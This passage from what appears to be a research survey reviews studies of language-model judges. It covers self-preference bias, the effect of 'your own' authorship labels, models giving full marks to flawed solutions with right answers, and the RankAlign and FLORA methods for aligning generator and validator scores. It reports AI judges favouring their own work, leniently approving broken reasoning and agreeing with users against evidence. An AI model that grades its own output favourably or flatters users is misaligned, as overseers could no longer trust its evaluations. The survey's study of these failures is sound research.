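One weakness is that two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. If the judge calculated 42 and the substitute gives 37, the judge may prefer 42 because it matches its own calculation, regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge and got similar results, though with larger standard errors. The remaining bias therefore doesn't seem to come only from the judge agreeing with its own answer.

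The control also casts doubt on the remedy of having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own mistakes less often when they did this. But when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for substitutes, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without making it more impartial.

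### Self-preference in newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work still finds self-preference in strong judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired responses of nearly equal quality, so that a judge had little reason to prefer its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response on a 10-point scale, and the average scores within each pair differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own response and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that did not include the judge's own responses.

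Several of the 20 models tested strongly favored their own responses, even though they were good at recognizing large differences in quality. Asking judges to compare responses on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. However, the paired responses are only roughly equal in quality. When human experts grouped 1,000 closely scored responses by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

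*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer, so it didn't need answers of equal quality. Eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model ranked all eight answers to a question without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. The answer's quality couldn't explain the difference, because all eight judges had ranked the same text.

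All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the list of grading criteria barely changed the average. In simulated conversations with patients, the gap was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Counting wins alone would have given a different result. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first more often than any other model. It placed its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, which was close to the maximum possible because they already placed its answers about second on average. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, but still placed them higher than the other judges did.

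Ranks and scores can also conflict, because a strict judge can give its own work a low score and everyone else's an even lower one. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used a 10-point scale for writing quality. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favored texts by their own model families by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points too low.

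Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so a gap between one judge's scores and the others' shows that they disagree, but not which is wrong. A model presumably writes answers it would rate highly. If it rates caution more highly than other models do, it will write cautious answers and rank them higher than the others do. Roytburg and colleagues' control accounts for cases where a judge can't recognize the better answer, but it wouldn't remove this difference in how models rate answers. Either way, the result is biased for a developer who wants an impartial ranking.

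### Story ideas with no writing style

To remove the influence of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge choices instead of prose. Each of ten models received the same 200 sentences describing possible story events, characters, settings and styles, and chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story. Each model repeated the task 30 times. No one wrote the stories, so the judges saw only lists of sentences that none of the models had composed.

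The choices still differed between models. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another ("dimensionality") and whether the story is worth telling ("tellability").

Before any adjustment, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. But other judges also liked Kimi's selections. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for how strict each judge is, how good each model's selections generally are, and how good each particular selection is:

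score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + selection.

Here "own" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise, so β_S is the remaining self-preference. With all ten judges included, it was +0.181 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used only two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality. Without these two, β_S fell to +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

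A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 can look biased in this calculation. If other judges rate its selections poorly, the statistical model predicts a low score from it too, so the 6 counts as favoritism. This could explain why removing the two judges had such a large effect.

Individual judges can still be biased when the average is near zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary in size between them, the average was still +0.181 but no longer significant, and the standard deviation across judges was 0.41. With a spread that large, some judges probably favor their own selections while others mark them down, so anyone who relies on a single judge needs to know that judge's bias.

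The researchers argue that the result also counts against familiarity as a cause, since each model should find its own selections most familiar. But perplexity measures how predictable the words are, and here every model chose from the same sentences. The experiment therefore removes most of what Wataoka and colleagues measured and can't rule out their explanation for ordinary text. Their explanation fits the stronger self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found in full answers, where each model chose its own words and content.

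### What happened when the judges saw labels

Chae and colleagues then told each judge where the selections had supposedly come from. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, matching one of its own selections with one by another model that it had rated almost equally in the blind test. Each judge had made only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair. The researchers showed every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The labels named no model, so a judge couldn't rely on a competitor's reputation.

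The table shows the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. The rows are similar partly because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own earlier scores. The label's equal effect in both rows is more informative, because it shows that a false label changed scores as much as a true one.

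All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "your own selection" than to those labeled "another language model". Compared with the blind ratings, six judges raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the first, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the second.

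The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, and raised the novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts. But it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. The judges may have seen the proposals labeled as their own as bolder, and so harder to carry out.

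### Why stated authorship seemed not to matter in code review

These results appear to conflict with the code-review test by Khullar and colleagues, where changing a patch's stated author typically moved a model's average rating by less than half a point.

Much of the conflict disappears when the effects are put on a common scale. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. Half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10 that Khullar and colleagues used, and the 0.20-point shift for research proposals is about 2% of its range. The two studies also asked different questions. Chae and colleagues asked whether labels had any consistent effect, and had thousands of ratings to detect a small one with. Khullar and colleagues asked whether labels could explain the much larger effect of placement. Labels could have a small, consistent effect in code review too, since a limit on how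 far the averages differ doesn't show whether they usually differ in the judge's favor.

The experiments also differ in ways that could change the size of the effect. Most obviously, story ideas are a matter of taste. A security weakness in a patch is something definite for the judge to find, but nothing in a list of 20 sentences settles how tellable the story is, so a label could influence the score more. However, subjectivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because labels also mattered in the multiple-choice experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues, where every question had a right answer.

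The scores also measured different things. In both experiments the judge rated one item at a time, but Khullar and colleagues' label test asked how dangerous an insecure patch was, while Chae and colleagues asked how good a selection was. The reversal for feasibility shows that a label can raise one kind of score and lower another. A judge might rate "its own" patch as more elegant without rating it as any safer. The two studies also used different models, and Chae and colleagues' judges were mostly newer and came from more companies.

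Experiments that name the supposed author give mixed results too. In the 2024 study of summaries, swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of news articles but made no clear difference on the other. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Popov put names such as "Document_from_Claude" on four texts he had written. Labels naming the judge's own model family changed the average score by −0.10 to +0.05 points on a 10-point scale compared with rival labels, depending on the judge.

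The labels had larger effects on some individual texts than those small averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when it was labeled "Claude" than when it carried a rival's name, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. On 90 texts written by language models, only Gemini 4 Argon clearly favored its own family's work when it was labeled as such, by 0.16 points. A name is a weaker test of self-favoritism than the words "your own", because a name also carries a reputation and the judge may not connect it with itself.

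To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to give the same judges both kinds of material, such as story selections and code patches with known test results. They would label each item as the judge's own or another model's, or leave it unlabeled, and place it in either an assistant turn or a user turn. They would ask the judges to rate the code for both elegance and security. If subjectivity explains the difference, the label should affect a judge's elegance rating of a patch more than its security rating of the same patch. If the choice of models explains it, the judges that respond to labels on stories should also respond to them on code. The patches should include both sound and faulty ones, because a label that raises every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged, while one that mainly raises the scores of faulty patches makes the judge worse at finding them.

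## Comparing how well models solve problems and grade solutions

Researchers test how much judging depends on solving by having the same model answer questions and grade answers to them. Developers usually expect a model to be better at grading than at solving. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system where one model both writes and grades competition proofs, gives the usual reason, which is that checking a proof seems easier than finding one.

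### Early comparisons

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) challenged this expectation by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarization and common sense. The models did each task in two ways, writing a response and picking the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at picking. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The "paradox" is a comparison with people, so it doesn't mean that a model picks worse than it writes.

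*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared how well each model answered questions and judged answers, using 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly but judged only 80% of other models' answers correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 79% at answering and 62% at judging, while PaLM-2, an older Google model, scored 66% and 70%. The two scores are hard to compare because a guess is far more likely to be right when judging an answer than when answering a trivia question. The judging score also depends on whose answers the model grades. GPT-4 judged 88% of GPT-3.5's answers correctly, but only 64% of those from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model.

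The inconsistency was clearer on questions the judge had answered correctly. The three models judged other models' answers to these questions with only 80% to 90% accuracy. PaLM-2 also failed to accept about 4% of its own correct answers, GPT-4 7.7% and GPT-3.5 18%.

### Solving and judging the same question

A model can be good at both solving problems and grading solutions overall, and still fail at them on different questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 11 judge models on 21 tasks, from school mathematics to creative writing. Each judge answered the questions itself, then said whether answers from three weaker models were correct. Overall, the models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges.

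For the question-by-question comparison, the researchers recorded whether the judge answered correctly (G), whether its verdict was correct (J) and whether the answer it judged was correct (A), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They then calculated the correlation between G and J after removing the influence of A:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

They made this adjustment because the judges leaned towards saying "correct". On average, the share of answers each judge approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. This bias made the judges more accurate on right answers, which are more common on easy questions that the judge itself can answer. Without the adjustment, G and J could rise together even if the judge did not use its own knowledge when grading.

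The adjusted correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability, because the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can't reach 1 when their success rates differ. If a judge answers 60% of questions correctly and gives correct verdicts 85% of the time, the unadjusted correlation is at most 0.51, even if every wrong verdict is on a question the judge couldn't answer. A correlation of 0.28 would then be more than half the maximum.

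Still, the judges didn't always apply their own correct answers when grading. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at judging wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, although having the right option should have been enough to reject any other.

The researchers then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average and brought it above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. The increase is largely a result of the method, because the judge now only has to compare two answers. The comparison usually leads to the right verdict if the judge's own answer is right, but otherwise the judge will tend to reject right answers and accept any that repeat its mistake. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than half the questions. This kind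 of reference would not help a model check its own answer, since the model would be comparing that answer with itself.

Models often compare a solution with their own without being told to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions from all 15 and found that judges tended to work out their own solution first. When judges rejected correct solutions to hard problems, they had made a mistake in their own working 39.1% of the time.

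### Right answers with broken reasoning

Comparing answers can also lead a judge to accept bad work. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset to test this, called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). It contains 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems, all with the answer that the original problem called for. The researchers started with school and competition problems that had sound solutions, then introduced one of four flaws:

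- a missing premise, where they removed a fact from the question but left it in the solution;
- shuffled reasoning, where they put the steps in random order;
- missing reasoning, where they deleted an essential step;
- circular reasoning, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote a solution that asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.

They also made two control sets of 861 solutions each, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. The models graded every solution from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one. To test solving, they also had the models attempt the 861 original problems.

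The nine models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, four from OpenAI (o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5). Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

The models did much worse at grading flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Their accuracy ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, so it gave full marks to almost half of the flawed solutions, although it could solve nearly all of the original problems.

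Gemini 3 Flash had written all of the wrong-answer solutions, so their writing style could have made them easier to reject. To check this, the researchers had Gemini write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still marked down 88.8% to 99.6% of these.

The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many missed shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps. The grading instructions may partly explain this. They include an example of a shuffled solution that gets a score of 1 and an example with an invented premise that gets a 0. They list "logical leaps" among the errors that get a 1, but give no example with a missing step.

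One problem concerns a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop straight to the 25 miles between stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction mentally. Some teachers might do the same. Full marks for solutions with shuffled steps are harder to excuse, because the instructions showed how to grade such solutions.

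### How people did on the same task

Sun and colleagues gave a similar test to 195 US adults, who each solved three school-level problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly, but their accuracy in grading VAIR solutions was 6.3 points lower, at 74.5%. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more tokens when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

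The table compares how often graders gave full marks to sound and flawed solutions. The models gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of sound solutions. The last column is the factor by which full marks raise the odds that a solution is sound.

| Grader | Sound solutions given full marks | VAIR solutions given full marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.5–96.6% | 74.8% | 1.2–1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.5–96.6% | 48.4% | 1.9–2.0 |
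| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5–96.6% | 46.3% | 2.0–2.1 |
| People | 83.1% | 25.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5–96.6% | 21.1% | 4.3–4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5–96.6% | 16.6% | 5.5–5.8 |

By this measure, people did better than GPT-5 but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The comparison favors people because the models also graded competition problems, which they found harder. People's scores also dropped less from solving to grading partly because they started lower, since a model that solves 95% of problems has more room to drop.

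People were close to chance when grading solutions with a missing step. Like the models, they may not have noticed the gap or may not have thought it deserved a lower mark. The models' poor grading of these solutions is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to models.

The gap is also much smaller in some newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did especially well on missing premises and shuffled reasoning, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve grading.

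### Whether models just check the answer

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an "answer confirmation bias". They think a model works out the answer, sees that the solution reaches the same answer, and then overlooks or excuses the faulty reasoning. They suspect this comes from training that rewards correct final answers, but they did not compare training methods.

Process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, have a similar weakness. The best one tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. To label a step automatically, developers often have a model continue from that step several times, then count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fix a gap in the reasoning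 and still reach the right answer, so a bad step can receive a good label.

To look for evidence of the bias, the researchers first read the grading models' reasoning traces, or summaries of them for closed models. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify each trace by whether the grader solved the problem first and how it treated the flaw. Graders often solved the problem first, and often missed the flaw or invented a justification for it. These justifications largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong.

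These classifications are rough, however. Haiku and a human annotator agreed on whether the grader had solved the problem first in 73 of 100 traces, a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.45. Haiku's instructions also defined "independent solving" to include glossing over the student's steps, so the category already includes part of the failure it is supposed to explain.

Some of the supposed excuses are debatable too. One question says that a collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and a circular solution surrounds the answer, 20 trucks, with invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks because it found a valid equation in the text. Haiku objected that the student never wrote that equation. GPT-6 Astra was generous, but it didn't make the equation up, since the solution does say that 20 is the number which, when doubled for the cars, completes the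 60.

Solving the problem first also can't fully explain graders' errors on questions with missing premises. The altered question lacks the information needed to solve it, so a grader can confirm the answer only by taking the missing fact from the solution or remembering the original problem.

### Probes and patching in four open models

Sun and colleagues also studied activations in four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and the 0.6B, 4B and 235B versions of Qwen3. They couldn't do this with the closed models, so the evidence from activations doesn't cover the leading systems.

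The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a solution is sound. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

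A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning, since the verdict always matched the truth in the training examples. It would then classify the flawed solutions that fooled the model as sound. When the researchers trained probes on random labels, accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the original probe had found a real pattern, but not whether that pattern was the verdict or the soundness of the reasoning.

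To address this, they trained another probe that also saw flawed solutions the model had accepted. For GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on such solutions was still near chance overall, but the results by type of flaw look different. The model rejected 22.8% of shuffled solutions, while the probe caught 84.0%. Even if the probe caught every one that the model rejected, it must also have caught at least about four-fifths of those the model accepted. This is difficult to reconcile with the researchers' claim that no linear probe can separate flawed solutions the model accepts from sound ones.

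On missing premises, the probe (66.4%) did no better than the model's own verdicts (68.2%). The model may therefore detect shuffled steps without reflecting this in its verdicts, but fail to detect missing premises. However, on shuffled steps, the probe might be picking up the unusual order of the text rather than a judgment by the model that the reasoning is invalid.

The researchers then tested whether a correct final answer causes models to accept flawed solutions. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. They recorded the model's activations at the changed answer and inserted them while the model was processing the original solution, a method called activation patching. Doing this at every layer changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases, depending on the model.

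This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but not that a right answer keeps the grader from noticing the flaw. A solution with a wrong answer should fail however good its reasoning is, so even a grader without confirmation bias would change its verdict. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a circular algebra solution after the patch because a coefficient was wrong, without citing the circular reasoning. Applying the same patch to sound solutions would show how much of the effect is ordinary answer-checking.

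### When the solution is the model's own

The VAIR solutions came from edited reference solutions and from Gemini 3 Flash, so a model that accepts one is not contradicting or excusing its own work. But the results show that a model can fail to grade solutions correctly even for problems it can solve. Generate-then-check tests, such as the incoherence test, can't show this on their own.

Solving a question again and comparing answers would be an especially weak way for a model to check its own work. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. With this check, it would approve its right answer 60% of the time and its wrong answer 40% of the time, so approval would raise the odds that the answer is right by a factor of only 1.5. It would reject any other wrong answer. This difference could help explain the leniency that Lu and colleagues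 found towards wrong solutions from the same model or family.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on their own natural errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 competition problems, and experts labeled each of the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions they kept. Each model then judged its own steps. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

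But this is a weak test. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because its verdict would be right exactly when the step was right. To score higher at grading than at solving, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones. The result shows that self-checking adds some information, but not that it catches most errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so these errors were probably hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. As a model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch, which could cancel some of the benefit of better grading.

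*QEDBENCH* (2026) found almost no favoritism towards solutions from the grader's own model family on university-level proofs, after adjusting for human ratings of quality and the grader's strictness. This suggests that the source of a proof matters little when a model grades it as a separate piece of work. Sun and colleagues also had models grade solutions as separate work, presenting each one as a student's homework. A coding agent often reviews its work in the same conversation where it wrote it, so any leniency towards text in assistant turns could add to the grading errors that Sun and colleagues measured.

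## When producing and approving should match, and training models so that they do

Even a perfect reasoner would not give an answer the same score as a generator and as a validator. A generator's probabilities must add up to 1 across all possible responses, so right answers have to share that total, while a validator judges each answer with a separate yes-or-no question. For example, a request to name a noble gas has seven right answers. A generator that chose evenly among them would give each a probability of about 14%, but a good validator should approve each one with near certainty.

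Some right answers are also much rarer than others. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a question about a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, to which "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct answers. A good validator should approve both, but a generator trained on ordinary text will usually choose "heart attack".

Even a perfect reasoner may reject its own answer. Suppose it has narrowed the date of a treaty to ten equally likely years and has to name one. Whichever year it picks has a 10% chance of being right, so when asked whether that year is right, it should say no. Some mismatches in generate-then-check tests may therefore be the result of forced guesses rather than contradictions.

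### Training the two roles to rank answers alike

A weaker requirement is that the generator and validator rank candidate answers in the same order. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this. Earlier tests mostly checked whether the validator approved the answer the generator had given. *RankAlign* scored a whole set of candidates, including ones the generator would rarely produce, because a model used as a judge has to assess text from any source.

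They expressed each score as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For the validator, this compares the probability of "yes" with that of "no". For the generator, p is the probability of the answer's first token. They measured consistency as the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. In one mismatch, a model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

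The training uses pairs of questions with candidate answers, chosen so that the generator gives one answer a clearly higher probability than the other. Let u_high be the log-probability that the validator says "yes" to the answer the generator favors, and u_low the same for the other answer. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(u_high − u_low), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

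The loss is 0.69 if the validator scores both answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the generator's preferred answer 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores that answer 2 lower. Training therefore pushes the validator to rank the answers as the generator does.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were naming categories, finding synonyms that fit a sentence, predicting the last word of a passage, and answering trivia questions. The correlation rose by 0.318 on average. For Gemma-2-2B on the category task, it rose from 0.764 to 0.942, and it reached 0.933 even when the test used words and categories absent from the training data. Training the generator to follow the validator's order usually raised the correlation less.

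The two roles can rank answers alike and still perform poorly. On trivia, training raised the correlation between them from 0.13 to 0.70 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the share of right answers that the validator approved fell from 100% to 5%. For the version trained as an assistant, that share fell from 64% to zero. The loss depends only on the order of the validator's scores, so lowering them all by the same amount carries no penalty. The original 100% doesn't show that the validator could tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer in that test was right.

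The generator can get worse too, because both roles use the same parameters. After training on trivia, Gemma-2-2B placed the right first token among its 100 most likely ones 44.5% of the time, down from 88.6%. Adding a term that compares the model with its original version brought the figure back to 86.0% and raised the correlation, though it did not help on every task.

The result also depends on how researchers define consistency. Training Gemma-2-2B on synonyms with a version of Li and colleagues' filter raised the model's approval of its own top answers from 41.5% to 93.4%, but lowered the correlation from 0.584 to 0.550.

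RankAlign has another problem when a question has several right answers. If the generator produces a common wrong answer more often than a rare right one, training pushes the validator to rank the wrong one higher. Fixing this requires a way to separate how valid an answer is from how often people say it.

### Deriving the relation between the two scores

In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how the two roles' probabilities should relate in an ideal reasoner. They start with a question and a list of every possible response. A belief state v marks each response as valid or invalid. A reasoner that is certain has a single belief state, while one that is unsure gives each state a probability p(v).

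As a validator, the reasoner should approve a response y with a probability equal to the total probability of the states that mark it valid:

p_V(y) = Σ p(v), summed over the states where y is valid.

As a generator, the reasoner draws a belief state and then picks one of the responses that the state marks valid. Let π(y | v) be the chance that it picks y in state v. This captures habits of speech, such as preferring "heart attack" to the medical term. The chance of producing y is then

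p_G(y) = Σ p(v) π(y | v), summed over the states where y is valid.

The other states add nothing, because the reasoner never gives an answer that the state it has drawn marks invalid.

The derivation also needs the chance that the reasoner would produce y if someone asked for a wrong answer. Let π′(y | v) be the chance that it picks y in that case, which is zero if v marks y valid. Then

p_G'(y) = Σ p(v) π′(y | v), summed over the states where y is invalid.

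Dividing p_G by p_V gives the average of π over the states where y is valid. Call this average A. It measures how readily the reasoner gives the answer when it believes the answer is right. Dividing p_G' by 1 − p_V gives the average of π′ over the states where y is invalid. Call this B. It measures how readily the reasoner offers the answer as a wrong one when it believes the answer is wrong. So

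p_V = p_G / A and 1 − p_V = p_G' / B.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G') · r, where r = B / A.

The left side is the odds that the answer is valid. If an answer is rare only because people seldom say it, A and B should both be small, and the rarity cancels out.

### An example with noble gases

These invented figures show how the relation works when r = 1:

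| Answer | Chance when asked for a noble gas (p_G) | Chance when asked for a wrong answer (p_G') | Odds that it is valid | Probability that it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.38 | 0.02 | 19 | 95% |
| Oganesson | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 19 | 95% |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 10% |

The reasoner produces "helium" 200 times as often as "oganesson", a synthetic element that few people mention, but it is equally sure of both. It also produces "hydrogen", which is wrong, about ten times as often as "oganesson", so RankAlign would train the validator to prefer hydrogen to oganesson. Dividing by p_G' correctly ranks oganesson above hydrogen.

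The helium row also shows how strong an assumption r = 1 is. Here A is 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.4, so B must be 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 as well. This means that a reasoner that believed helium was not a noble gas, when asked for a wrong answer, would have to choose helium 40% of the time, despite having thousands of wrong answers to choose from. If the figure were 0.4%, which might be more realistic, r would be 0.01 and p_G / p_G' would overstate the odds a hundredfold.

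But ranking answers to a single question only requires r to be about the same for every candidate, not equal to 1, because a constant factor leaves the order unchanged. The correction fails when r differs between answers, for example if a model asked for a wrong answer favors tempting mistakes over absurd ones.

### Where real models differ from the ideal

The theorem requires every answer to be either valid or invalid, which doesn't suit essays or partly correct solutions. It also assumes the validator is never completely certain. This is a mild condition, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any output.

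The other assumptions are harder to meet. Both roles must draw on one consistent set of beliefs, which language models lack. The generator must also never give an answer it believes is wrong. A real model can make a mistake on a task it understands, or agree with a user despite having better evidence that the user is wrong.

Researchers also have to estimate each probability with a prompt, and the prompt for p_G' is probably the least reliable. Developers train models to give right answers, so asking for a wrong one may not show what the model believes is wrong. Researchers can't measure r directly either, because it depends on the hidden belief states. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular model is inconsistent. It suggests a better score to compare with the validator's, and experiments have to test whether that score works.

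### Training with the corrected score

The training method that Rodriguez and colleagues built on the theorem is called FLORA, for Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment. In place of the generator's raw log-probability, it uses

s(y) = log p_G(y) − log p_G'(y).

One version of FLORA estimates p_G' by prompting the model for a wrong answer. Another version, which needs less compute, replaces p_G' with the probability the model assigns to the text without the question.

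FLORA teaches the generator to follow the validator, which is the opposite direction from RankAlign's main version. It takes two answers to the same question that the validator scores differently. If y⁺ is the one with the higher validator score and y⁻ the other, the first part of the loss is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)).

When the data include correct labels, two more parts of the loss train the generator to produce correct answers and the validator to judge answers correctly. The researchers also drop any labeled answer that the validator has put on the wrong side of a pair, so that the first part of the loss doesn't train the model on a known mistake.

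The correction helps even without training. In one test, the model had to turn a sentence into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Short emails with too few placeholders had high raw scores, partly because every extra token lowers a text's probability. The raw score's AUROC for separating right from wrong emails was 0.431, worse than guessing. The corrected score reached 0.853, and training raised it to 0.908.

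The researchers tested FLORA on following instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category. They used Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-9B, excluding any combination of task and model where the validator's AUROC was below 0.65. In the table, "best alternative" is the highest score among the untrained model and three other training methods, including RankAlign. The FLORA figures come from whichever of its two versions did better.

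| Task and model | AUROC, best alternative | AUROC, FLORA | Correlation, best alternative | Correlation, FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 0.782 | 0.851 | 0.355 | 0.628 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.754 | 0.796 | 0.328 | 0.447 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.490 | 0.763 |
| Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.695 | 0.685 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.752 | 0.738 |
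| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.704 | 0.694 |

The largest gain in AUROC was 7.3 points, for Gemma-4-31B on Python. Correlation rose by about 27 points in that setting and for Gemma-2-9B on instructions. FLORA had the highest AUROC in four of the six settings and tied in one. It lost in the sixth, Qwen on Python, where ordinary training on labeled answers did best.

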